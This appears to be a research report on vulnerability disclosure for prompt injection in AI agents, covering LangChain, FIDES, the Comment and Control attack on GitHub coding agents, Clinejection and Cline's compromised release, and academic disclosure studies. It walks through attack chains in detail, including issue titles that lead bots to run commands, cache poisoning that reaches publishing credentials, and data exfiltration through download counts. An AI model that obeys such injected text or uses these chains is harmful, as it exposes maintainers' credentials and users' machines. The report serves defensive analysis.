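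An attacker could use the flaw to steal secrets from the application's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The loading code inserted these values into rebuilt objects by default. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, also identified a permitted object that contacted a web address as soon as LangChain created it. An attacker could choose the address and have a secret sent there without seeing the model's replies.

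The report meets LangChain's current test because, although prompt injection delivered the data, the vulnerability was a missing step in the framework's saving code. The default settings made it worse. A warning about loading untrusted data would not have protected developers who never called the loading function themselves.

LangChain's maintainers handled the case quickly. The researcher reported the flaw through the bounty platform huntr on 4 December, and the maintainers acknowledged it the next day and published an advisory on 24 December. They paid the researcher $4,000, up from a previous highest award of $125. Besides adding the missing step, they turned off the automatic loading of secrets, restricted which objects the code could rebuild and blocked a risky template format. The maintainers accepted that these changes would break some existing applications in order to make the defaults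 safer.

MITRE's short public record, *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), explains the missing step but not how an attack could pass through the model. It lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions. OSV's entry, added in June 2026, lists only versions before 0.3.81 as affected, so a scanner relying on that entry alone would miss vulnerable 1.x releases.

A related flaw from May 2026 shows that LangChain doesn't apply its rule on developer responsibility automatically. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) lists four conditions for exposure, including that the developer passes structured input to LangChain without validating it. Although LangChain could have treated that omission as the developer's fault, it published a fix because its own older code was rebuilding a wider range of objects than it needed to. The same release blocked a way to bypass the protection added in December.

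### What the patches leave unchanged

The update to the hotel agent prevents a city name from being run as code, but none of these patches makes a model less susceptible to prompt injection. Hostile text can still make the agent search for the wrong city or recommend an attacker's hotel. If the developer has also given the agent an email tool, the text may make it send a guest's details to a stranger.

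Maintainers can name a fixed version in these advisories because they guarantee only that the framework will handle a particular piece of model output safely. An advisory for the misused email tool would require them to make a guarantee about which actions an agent may take after reading text from a stranger.

### FIDES and a promise that researchers can test

Microsoft has begun to make that kind of promise in Agent Framework, another of its open-source projects for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) as an experimental feature. Like CaMeL, FIDES puts the protection in code outside the model.

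FIDES gives each piece of content an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or, for the most sensitive data, user identity). When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. Developers declare which labels each sensitive tool accepts, and the framework compares these with the labels on everything the agent has read. If they conflict, the framework blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

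Microsoft's example closely resembles the issue-summarising agent and the attack on it. FIDES labels the stranger's issue untrusted and public. If the model follows the planted instruction and the agent opens a file of secrets, FIDES labels the contents private. The comment tool accepts only public material, so the framework blocks the comment. A tool that writes files cannot run once the agent has read untrusted text.

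By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model. A second model with no tools reads the text and returns a summary or an answer, which is still labeled untrusted.

The rule is useful for disclosure because it has a definite outcome. If a tool meant to refuse untrusted content runs without approval after the agent has read a stranger's issue, the framework has failed to do what Microsoft documented. A researcher can report that failure against a particular version without arguing about how susceptible the model is. Microsoft does not say in its post whether it would treat such a bypass in an experimental feature as a vulnerability.

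The protection depends on correct labels. FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label an email reader loses the protection without any warning. Microsoft is asking users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. Labels can also be wrong, as in the example, where files from the repository count as trusted even though an outside contributor may have written some of them.

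With strict labels, once an untrusted issue enters the context, everything the agent does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the issue. An agent that reads issues and edits files would need approval repeatedly, and people who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them. Microsoft acknowledges that the prompts explain little about why a call needs approval. The second model can also handle only a single exchange at a time.

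The example policy is also narrower than Microsoft's introduction suggests. Microsoft promises there that the comment tool will not run while untrusted content is in scope, but in the walkthrough the policy blocks the comment only because the secrets are private. If the walkthrough is accurate, a stranger could still get the agent to post a misleading public comment in the maintainer's name.

FIDES might not have stopped the attack on the hotel search either. It controls whether a tool may run, and a developer would have little reason to bar a search tool from handling untrusted text. The flaw was in what the search did with the city name once it ran.

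## Bounties without advisories for three GitHub coding agents

Microsoft's example for FIDES, in which a stranger's issue leads an agent to publish a secret, closely resembles attacks on real products. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack that Guan named Comment and Control, which made three coding agents on GitHub reveal the credentials they ran with. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had each paid a bounty for the finding, but that none had published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID.

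In June, other flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI did receive CVE IDs. Attacks exploiting those flaws also began with text or files from strangers, so the source of the input can't explain why some flaws received CVE IDs and others didn't.

### How a stranger's text reached the credentials

GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs. A maintainer writes a workflow, a file that lists the steps and the events that start them, such as a new issue or a new pull request (a proposed change to the code). The steps often use ready-made components, called actions, that other people publish. The maintainer can give the job access to secrets, such as a key for a paid service or a token that can change the repository.

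An AI agent in a workflow needs a key for its model and usually a GitHub token for posting results. It also reads the issue or pull request it is working on. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) showed that text in a title, an issue or a comment could lead the agent to collect the credentials on its machine and include them in its output. The output appeared on GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

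Two of the three tools are open source. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Its code copied each pull request's title directly into the model's prompt. Google's Gemini CLI Action runs the Gemini CLI agent on issues and other routine work. Either workflow can start automatically when a stranger opens a pull request or comments on an issue.

GitHub Copilot Agent is a closed-source service that writes code for the issues people assign to it. An attacker hides instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. The attack works only if someone on the project, who sees just a harmless request, assigns the issue to Copilot.

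GitHub already limits the attack on Anthropic's tool. By default, it withholds secrets from workflows started by pull requests from forks, the copies of a repository in which outsiders usually prepare their changes. Guan acknowledges that some maintainers configure their workflows to grant secrets anyway. The restriction also doesn't apply to issues, which the attack on the Gemini tool used.

### What each vendor paid for and changed

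| Tool | Reported | Vendor's rating | Bounty | Change | Advisory or CVE ID by mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | 9.4, critical | $100 | Blocked one command, updated the documentation | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | After the Claude finding | None reported | $1,337 | Added guardrail text to the system prompt | None |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | By March 2026 | "Informative", then a known limitation | $500 | None announced | None |

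Guan's first report to Anthropic showed only that a pull request's title could make the agent run a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal credentials. After Guan showed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and then blocked the system command Guan had used. Guan objects that other commands can obtain the same information and that the agent should have only the tools a code review requires. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, but the objection is sound because the action still gives the agent more access than it needs.

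Google's change was weaker. It added instructions to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. If David C is right, such instructions can't guarantee that the agent will resist prompt injection.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling it a known issue that its staff could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the system to keep these credentials away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and awarded $500. It described the problem as an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

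The bounties were small, but the missing advisories matter more to users, who don't learn about a flaw when the vendor only pays the researcher who reported it.

### A pinned version and no reason to update

A workflow can run the latest code from an action's main branch, or it can be pinned to a particular version. Pinning is a common precaution because an attacker who takes over the action's repository then cannot change what the workflow runs. However, a pinned workflow also doesn't get fixes automatically.

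Anthropic's sample workflow for Claude Code Security Review follows the main branch. Maintainers who copied it would have received the change that blocked the command automatically, probably without noticing, but those who had pinned an earlier version would still be running the old code. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly on pinned versions and might never learn of the danger without an advisory.

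Without an advisory, Dependabot and similar scanners had nothing to match. The maintainer could have found the change in the action's commit history, but had no particular reason to look. They also had no reason to replace their keys or search old logs for signs of theft. A warning to check the logs is more useful because an attacker can later remove most of the visible traces from a pull request.

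Writing a good advisory for Anthropic's action would have been difficult. Users who follow the main branch have no release number to compare, so Anthropic would have had to identify the affected code by commit or date. Calling the new version "fixed" would also have been misleading if other commands could still reveal the credentials.

Neither difficulty justifies publishing no advisory. A CVE ID does not require a fix, and an advisory can recommend a workaround. Anthropic could have told users not to run the action on strangers' pull requests and to replace any credentials it might have exposed. For a maintainer with a pinned version, that advice would have been more useful than the update.

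Copilot's users cannot pin a version because GitHub runs the service. An advisory would still have helped them look for past attacks, for example by checking for hidden instructions in issues they had assigned to Copilot. Amazon published a record for the Kiro Web flaw even though its customers had nothing to install.

### Whether the warnings reached anyone

None of the vendors answered Lyons's questions, so this account of their positions relies on their documentation and their replies to Guan. Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In the action's README, Anthropic advises using the action only on trusted pull requests and recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors.

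Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the coding agent behind the action, makes users responsible for the permissions they grant and the commands they approve. One vendor's system card, a document about a model's tests and limits, may also have contained a warning. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* credits the card with predicting the problem.

This position is reasonable, within limits. Anthropic cannot see which events start a customer's workflow or which secrets the customer puts in it. The tool is also still useful when restricted to trusted pull requests. Anthropic introduced automated security reviews to catch vulnerabilities before code reaches production, and a company can do that with its own employees' changes.

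People who already used the action were unlikely to see the warnings. According to Lyons, Anthropic updated the README's security section in November, after Guan's report, so anyone who had installed the action earlier would have had to reread it. Maintainers are even less likely to look in a system card, because they need the sample workflow to add an action and have little reason to read about the model's tests.

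The advice to review commands before approving them also applies only when somebody is watching. In an automated workflow, the agent runs commands without asking, and the maintainer may not see what it did until the result appears on the pull request.

Aikido, a security company, reports that despite this kind of warning, many workflows in real projects inserted strangers' text directly into prompts for Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own AI service. It also found agents with tools that could take privileged actions in the repository. Cline's maintainers used a similar GitHub action.

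Anthropic did much the same in its own repository. GMO Flatt Security describes a workflow there that used Anthropic's more general Claude Code action to sort incoming issues and gave the job access to a GitHub token. The action was supposed to check who had triggered it, but one of its modes did not verify that the account belonged to a person. In June, Microsoft (2026) disclosed that the same action could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content.

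Nobody has measured how many maintainers read the warnings, and some may have understood the risk and accepted it. But Anthropic's engineers presumably knew that agents are susceptible to prompt injection, and they still ran one on issues filed by strangers. Sorting such issues is among the most obvious uses for these tools. Many maintainers would therefore have to give up the feature they wanted to follow the advice to use the tools only on trusted text.

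### The Gemini CLI advisory and CVE-2026-12537

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. Google credits other researchers, Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, and does not mention Comment and Control. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces the full advisory, which covers two flaws and has a severity score of 10.

The first flaw was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it when nobody was present to answer questions. If the folder contained a stranger's pull request, the stranger's settings could run code on the machine.

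The second flaw could leave maintainers exposed even if they followed Google's safety advice. Google recommended giving the agent a strict list of permitted commands when using it on strangers' issues. But in the mode that skips approval prompts, Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list, so allowing one harmless command let the agent run any command. An attacker could then run code by putting a prompt injection in an issue.

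Google's advisory gives the information that the pinned users Guan described lacked. It lists the affected versions of both Gemini CLI and the GitHub action, and asks anyone who has pinned Gemini CLI to a specific version in their workflow to upgrade and check their settings. The action normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI automatically, but Google warned that every workflow using the action still needed a manual review, because the stricter rules could stop some workflows from working, sometimes without an error message.

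Scanners could flag the flaw before it had a CVE ID. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026), an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, appeared on 27 April and lists the CVE ID as not available. CVE-2026-12537 followed on 24 June. The ID evidently reached a different audience, since the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026), a government alert, came out five days later, more than two months after Google's advisory.

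MITRE's CVE record, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), describes only the flaw in how the agent loaded settings from a folder. It omits the command list and prompt injection, although it links to the advisory that covers both. A security team that relied on the record alone could conclude that its workflow was safe because the workflow handled only issues and never opened strangers' code.

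### CVE-2026-54316 in Claude Code

Anthropic's flaw was in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face in advance, though anyone can publish files there. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that injected text could make the agent request an attacker's files from the site without asking the user, even if the user had restricted which tools the agent could run. The site counts downloads, so the attacker could encode stolen data in the pattern of requests and read it from the counts.

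The record, published on 23 June, lists every version from 0.2.54 up to the fixed release, 2.1.163. It scores the flaw 6.0 (medium), while *CVE-2026-54316*, a page by the security company Wiz, scores it 9.1 (critical). The two use different versions of CVSS, but that doesn't fully account for the gap. Under the older version, which Wiz uses, a flaw that harms only confidentiality cannot score above 8.6, so the 9.1 must include some harm to integrity or availability. The official record rates both as none. The lower score fits the description better, though a stolen token could let an attacker do further damage elsewhere.

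The flaw was part of a larger attack. Novee, which had also reported the Gemini problem, presented its research at the Black Hat security conference in August. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Novee attacked the vendors' own GitHub repositories in their default configurations. In Anthropic's case, a hostile issue led to code running on the machine and the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches while handling Novee's report and eventually assigned the one ID.

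The CVE record covers only the hidden channel through Hugging Face. It would help a user decide whether to update Claude Code, but it doesn't describe everything Novee found or Anthropic fixed.

### Why these flaws received IDs

Severity does not explain the difference. Anthropic published nothing about the flaw in Claude Code Security Review, which it rated 9.4, but later published a CVE record for a flaw it rated 6.0. Prompt injection doesn't explain the difference either, because the attack through Hugging Face and half of Google's advisory also depended on prompt injection.

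A better explanation is that Claude Code and Gemini CLI had failed to enforce particular restrictions. Claude Code was supposed to ask before contacting an unapproved site, and Gemini CLI was supposed to run only commands on a list. The vendors could fix these controls and name a version in which they worked. Claude Code Security Review had no restriction on its tools for Guan to bypass, and Anthropic disclaimed any protection against prompt injection. This distinction is close to OpenClaw's rule, and it could discourage vendors from adding restrictions, because they may later have to announce that a restriction failed, whereas without one they can call the same theft a documented limit.

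Version numbers also partly explain the lack of advisories, but only for Anthropic. Claude Code has numbered releases, but the sample workflow for Claude Code Security Review follows a branch, so a scanner has no version number to compare. Google could list versions, as its April advisory did for the action that Guan had attacked. Its difficulty was probably that extra text in a prompt does not make any version safe.

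The lack of an advisory is hardest to defend for Copilot. GitHub had added three protections outside the model: a filter that removed credentials from the environment of the agent's commands, a scan for secrets in its output, and a network firewall. Guan got past all three. The filter was meant to withhold the credentials but left them readable elsewhere on the same machine. The CVE rules generally exclude ways around imperfect detection techniques, and GitHub could argue that the scan for secrets is one, but that argument does not cover the filter. GitHub knew about the weakness, but Copilot's users had no public notice that would have let them account for it.

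OpenAI's Codex, the third product in Novee's research, also has no CVE ID in Underhill's account. An attacker could plant instructions in AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for the agent, and a later stage of the same workflow would follow them. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input. Novee's researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Those organisations would have to find OpenAI's new documentation and change their workflows themselves.

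## The unanswered report to Cline

The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, also let an AI agent read issues from strangers. On 21 December 2025 they added a bot, based on one of Anthropic's GitHub actions, to answer and sort new issues. On 1 January 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported that an attacker could use an issue's title to take over the bot and get the credentials the maintainers use to publish Cline. Khan got no answer and made the flaw public on 9 February. Eight days later, someone used one of those credentials to release a version of Cline that installed another program on users' machines.

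### From an issue title to the release credentials

According to Khan's *Clinejection*, anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue, and the bot could run operating-system commands. The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt, so an attacker could use the title to tell the bot to install a package the attacker controlled. Packages can contain scripts that run during installation, so the attacker's code could run before the model had a chance to inspect it. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, and the bot complied every time.

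The bot's GitHub token could not change Cline's code, and the only secret the bot could access directly was a key for Anthropic's models. The publishing credentials belonged to another workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night.

But the two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded software so that later jobs don't have to fetch it again. An attacker who controlled the bot could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly workflow would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases, because Cline used the same publisher account and package for both.

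| Step | What made it possible | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text steers the bot | The workflow put issue titles into the prompt | Prompt injection |
| The bot runs the attacker's code | Anyone could trigger a bot that had a command line | Excessive permissions |
| Altered files reach the release workflow | The release workflow trusted a shared cache | Ordinary build security |
| The attacker can publish normal releases | Nightly and normal releases used equivalent credentials | Ordinary build security |

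Only the first step of the attack needs a language model. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares the case with the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, in which attackers used a misconfigured GitHub workflow to get code into the build and publish malicious packages. (Snyk has a security partnership with Cline.) The bot made the same kind of attack easier to start, since a sentence in an issue title was enough. A release workflow that did not use the shared cache would have blocked this route to the publishing credentials, even if the bot followed every instruction in an issue title.

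### Thirty-nine days of silence

Khan submitted the report through GitHub's private form and emailed Cline's security address the same day. Another researcher tried to help by asking the team on Discord. Khan then wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and sent a direct message to Cline's chief executive on 18 January. Khan sent a last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number.

Cline had been slow to respond before. In August 2025 the security company Mindgard reported four flaws in the agent, three of which it considered critical. Text in a project's files could make Cline run commands without the user's approval. According to Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), Cline first acknowledged the flaws after 63 days, the day after Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact. Cline's vice-president of engineering then promised better documentation for the prompt injection flaws.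 Two days later Mindgard found that its attacks no longer worked, but Cline never told Mindgard what had changed.

Khan waited 39 days before publishing, less than the 45 days allowed by the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle reports, or the 90 days allowed by Google's Project Zero. Those deadlines give vendors time to write and distribute a fix, but Cline needed much less time because it could remove the bot from its own repository without waiting for users to install anything. GitHub's guidance also allows publication when maintainers do not respond, and the CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy.

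The security company ThreatDown is stricter. Its *Responsible Disclosure Program Guidelines* call it irresponsible to release details before a fix exists, saying this "does more harm than good". That rule is sensible while a vendor is working on a fix, but it would keep a flaw secret indefinitely if the vendor never answered.

Waiting longer doesn't always help either. Mindgard reported a flaw in the code editor Cursor in December 2025 and tried for seven months to get a response, according to its *Cursor 0day*. Cursor responded publicly only after Mindgard published the details, and Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* describes the reply as unsatisfying. Publication was riskier in that case because the flaw was in software on users' machines, and they had no fix to install.

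Khan could still have done more before publishing. Khan's timeline does not mention giving Cline a publication date, as Mindgard had done in November, or asking a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center to step in. Sending a warning with a date would have taken little effort, though Cline had already ignored several messages.

### The wrong token

Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within about 30 minutes of Khan's post and began replacing its credentials. It also stopped its release workflows from using the cache.

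The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked for npm, which distributes Cline's command-line version, and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced every publishing credential and found no unauthorised releases, and that users did not need to do anything.

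The npm token was still active. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that staff had deleted the wrong token. They then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish Cline 2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous release, but the package contained an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the personal agent. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the release stood out because a user account had published it by hand instead of through the automated process. Version 2.3.0 remained available for about eight hours, until Cline published version 2.4.0, deprecated 2.3.0 and revoked the correct token.

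The widely repeated figure of about 4,000 downloads also comes from StepSecurity. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays another company's blog post and repeats a headline that equates downloads with compromised machines. As with OX's download figures, the number of affected machines could be lower than the number of downloads. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

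Likhith considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install, because its gateway can run commands and keeps running after a restart. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, rates the overall impact as low, since the release neither set up nor started the gateway. Plate's assessment fits the evidence better, because the added instruction only installed the package, though the same access would have let the attacker install something much worse.

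### Whether publication enabled the attack

If the attacker stole the token by taking over the bot, the theft almost certainly happened before 9 February, so Khan's post is unlikely to have caused it, although the dates suggest that it did. Snyk says that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure, but the bot had been gone for more than a week by then. Someone who first learned of the flaw from the post would have had about half an hour to take over the bot, and would then have needed a nightly release to run before Cline secured that workflow.

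A deleted GitHub issue is also direct evidence of an earlier attempt. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered it from an archive of public GitHub activity. The issue dates from 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post, and its title contained an instruction for the bot to install a package from the attacker's copy of Cline. The account that opened it had a name that imitated GitHub's own automation.

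Khan had been watching Cline's workflows for signs of exploitation and found suspicious failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched traces left by Cacheract, Khan's open-source tool for demonstrating cache attacks. This strengthened the case for publishing, because keeping a flaw secret does little to protect users once someone else appears to be exploiting it.

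The attacker may still have learned the method from Khan. From 2 January, anyone could read the test issues in Khan's public test copy of the repository. The attacker's title used the same invented package name as some of those tests. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method by monitoring Khan's public activity, and the matching name is good evidence for this.

Khan was right to test on a copy, and stresses in a later note quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* that none of the overt testing took place on Cline's own repository. But a private copy would have kept the demonstration secret while Cline had the report. Using a public copy deserves more criticism than publishing after 39 days. Khan is still not the only possible source, because Cline's workflow was public and Aikido had already described the same kind of misconfiguration.

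Bargury attributes the attack with high confidence to the account that opened the January issue, and thinks its owner was probably a bug bounty hunter giving a demonstration. The account had also probed a test repository where the software company New Relic invited such research, and the program installed in the attack was harmless. Bargury's explanation is plausible, although installing software on strangers' machines goes well beyond a demonstration. The link between the January issue and the February release is circumstantial, because Bargury could not recover the code that the issue led the bot to run, and Cline's post-mortem does not establish when the token was stolen.

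Cline acknowledges that it did not address the report until Khan went public, so publication forced the fix. Publication probably did not enable the theft, but it could have affected the timing of the February release, because anyone holding a stolen token then knew that Cline was replacing its credentials. There is no evidence of what prompted the attacker to act.

Waiting the full 45 or 90 days would have left the bot running longer after someone had begun to attack it. A quick reply from Cline would have helped much more. Cline could have prevented the attack that Bargury traced by removing the bot at any time in the first 26 days after Khan's report.

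### What Cline changed

In its post-mortem, Cline accepts that giving the bot a command line was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It removed the bot and said that any replacement would be read-only and unable to run commands. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one no longer works instead of relying on a management page.

Cline also says it now publishes to npm exclusively through a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run and uses no long-lived tokens. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* reports that Cline had already set up such a process but the attacker's token bypassed it, so the important change is that this is now the only way to publish. Plate advises other maintainers to disable publication with traditional tokens too.

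The post-mortem leaves out the anonymous warning of 10 February. Cline was more open in a message to Khan. It admitted that Khan had been right to question whether it had replaced all the credentials, and that it should have investigated more carefully. Cline had earlier called its response time to the original report "unacceptable".

Cline promised a formal disclosure process for future reports, with defined response times. It also said it would actively monitor its security mailbox and GitHub's private reports. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now directs researchers to a reporting programme.

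A later case suggests that reports to Cline do reach someone. In May 2026 the security company Oasis Security disclosed a critical flaw in Cline's Kanban server, a local program for managing the agent's tasks. Any website a developer visited could send commands to the agent. Oasis's *Cross the Cline* says that Oasis told Cline before publishing and that version 0.1.66 fixed the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Sagi Layani of Oasis as saying that Cline's team "responded very quickly". This is only one case, but Cline handled it clearly better than the reports from Mindgard and Khan.

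### A flaw with no version to replace

OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026) lists the Kanban flaw as CVE-2026-44211. The flaw Khan found has no equivalent record, even though it put far more users at risk. The Kanban server is part of a package that people install, while the bot existed only in Cline's own repository.

The CVE definition refers to weaknesses in a "Product", and some CNAs apply this strictly. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, for example, assigns an ID only if the flaw is present in publicly released software. Khan had earlier found a flaw that met this condition. *CVE-2023-49291 and More* (Khan, 2024) describes a flaw in a reusable GitHub action that made other projects' workflows vulnerable when they used it. Cline's bot also relied on a reusable action, but the dangerous permissions came from Cline's own settings.

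CNAs are inconsistent about this. CraftedSignal lists CVE-2026-40313 for PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents, because the project's own GitHub workflows could expose a token. The record covers versions up to 4.5.139, but installing a newer version does not fix a workflow in PraisonAI's repository.

The case for giving version 2.3.0 a CVE ID was stronger. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA MAY treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to make it malicious. Two GitHub actions compromised in 2025, tj-actions/changed-files and one from reviewdog, are precedents. FortiGuard Labs' *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* reports that both incidents received CVE IDs and that CISA added them to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A CNA could still have declined to assign an ID in Cline's case, since the rule is discretionary and OpenClaw is not malware.

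Cline instead published a GitHub advisory without a CVE ID. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists 2.3.0 as the only affected version and 2.4.0 as the fix, and rates the severity as low. Scanners can use that entry to find the bad release. OSV also has a malware record for the release, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) flags it too and lists the CVE ID as unavailable. Snyk's entry is dated 10 April, nearly two months after the release.

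Bargury objects to the low rating, arguing that the breach was as serious as such incidents get. The rating fits what version 2.3.0 did to the people who installed it, but it understates a breach that exposed Cline's ability to publish software to millions of developers. The advisory attributes the release to a compromised token and doesn't mention the bot or prompt injection, so anyone who counts prompt injection cases from advisories would miss this one, as they would the Semantic Kernel flaws.

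While the bot was running, the usual security advice to upgrade would have been of little use, because the versions already installed were sound and the next update might come from an attacker. Khan therefore advised users to turn off automatic updates and stay on a version known to be good. Cline could hardly have given that advice before removing the bot without drawing attention to the flaw. After 9 February, it no longer had that reason to stay silent, and the anonymous email gave it good cause to warn users that someone might be able to publish in its name.

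## What happened when researchers reported flaws in bulk

Khan's report to Cline went unanswered for 39 days, and Pillar's report to Anomaly led to a fix but no advisory. Individual cases like these can't show how often maintainers respond, partly because researchers have more reason to write about a report that went badly. Three academic teams have each tested several agents and recorded what happened to their reports. A fourth team has read AI vendors' policies for accepting or refusing such reports.

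### One attack and 67 vendors

The largest of the three tests covered email agents, which search, summarise and send messages in a user's mailbox. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, searched GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, and found 104 candidate applications. They kept the 63 that connected a language model to a working email service and completed a task with a test mailbox. They then sent hostile emails to their own accounts, which held invented private data, and counted an attack as successful if the agent exposed that data.

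Every application failed with each of the six models the researchers tried, after fewer than two attempts on average. They report 870 combinations of application, model and email service, though 63 of these seem to be counted twice. They also attacked agents built on four open-source frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex, Griptape and aiwaves-cn/agents), and 353 of 480 attempts succeeded.

They reported the problem to the suppliers of all four frameworks and all 63 applications.

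| Recipients | Contacted | Acknowledged the risk | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Applications | 63 | 18 | 29% |
| Total | 67 | 22 | 33% |

Frameworks plausibly respond more often, since a large framework usually has a security policy and someone to read reports, while a small email application may have one developer. But the sample includes only four frameworks. Even if frameworks in general acknowledged only half of such reports, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four did.

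The reports also led to 16 CVE IDs, so at most 24% of the vendors had one if each ID covers a single vendor's product. None of the flaws with IDs had been fixed when Wu and colleagues published, so they withheld the IDs to keep attackers from using them to find vulnerable products. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents readers from checking who assigned the IDs or what advice the records contain for users.

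It is also unclear what the 22 vendors agreed to. The researchers write that vendors "formally acknowledged the identified risks", which could mean accepting a defect in the product or only agreeing that email agents are susceptible to prompt injection. The researchers blame a missing check. The email tools they examined verify that a tool call has the right form and permissions, but not that an email's claims about the state of the mailbox are true. When they added such a check to a prototype, none of 480 attacks succeeded. They designed the check for this particular attack, so it might not stop others, but the result shows that framework maintainers could do something useful without waiting for better models.

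OpenClaw's maintainers would probably reject the same report, because an attack cannot get past a check that doesn't exist.

### Fifteen issues, and others left off the list

The second team, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), examined eight coding agents in *Takedown*, five of them with public source code. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and studied the code, reverse-engineering it where necessary. In five of the eight agents, they could run any command on the user's machine without the user's approval, and in four they could steal files from anywhere on it. They do not name the agents because they were still discussing the flaws with vendors.

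The researchers list 15 issues they reported. Vendors had fixed two (13%) and assigned them CVE IDs. The researchers write that two others duplicated earlier reports, but their table marks three as duplicates. The remaining ten are marked only as "reported", so readers can't tell whether a vendor was preparing a fix or had never replied.

The 13% is also too high as a measure of acceptance, because the table leaves out further issues that vendors rejected as intended behaviour. Lee and colleagues don't say how many there were. If there were five, for example, the share that vendors fixed and numbered would fall to 10%.

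The vendors rejected these issues mainly because their rules exclude attacks the user initiates. They applied this exclusion to indirect prompt injection, where the user asks the agent to read a web page or open a repository that turns out to be hostile. The researchers reply that people search the web and copy repositories all the time. This is convincing because nearly every indirect prompt injection begins with a user giving an agent an ordinary task. A rule that excludes all such attacks would also exclude those that get past an approval check. CVSS handles these cases better, because a flaw that requires a user's action gets a lower score but still counts as a flaw.

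Both CVE IDs went to mistakes in how an agent parsed operating-system commands. Similarly, the vendors of Claude Code and Gemini CLI assigned IDs when a control they had built did not work. But other failures of existing controls in the same table had no IDs at publication. One was a faulty list of permitted commands, and in two agents the model could call tools that the user had disabled.

### What vendors say they will accept

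Researchers can look for such exclusions before they start. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner. They found no public reporting channel for 96, or 36%. The other 168 vendors' documents ranged from full bug bounty rules to a contact address with a few lines of text. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws.

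The policies that do mention them treat some kinds much more favourably than others.

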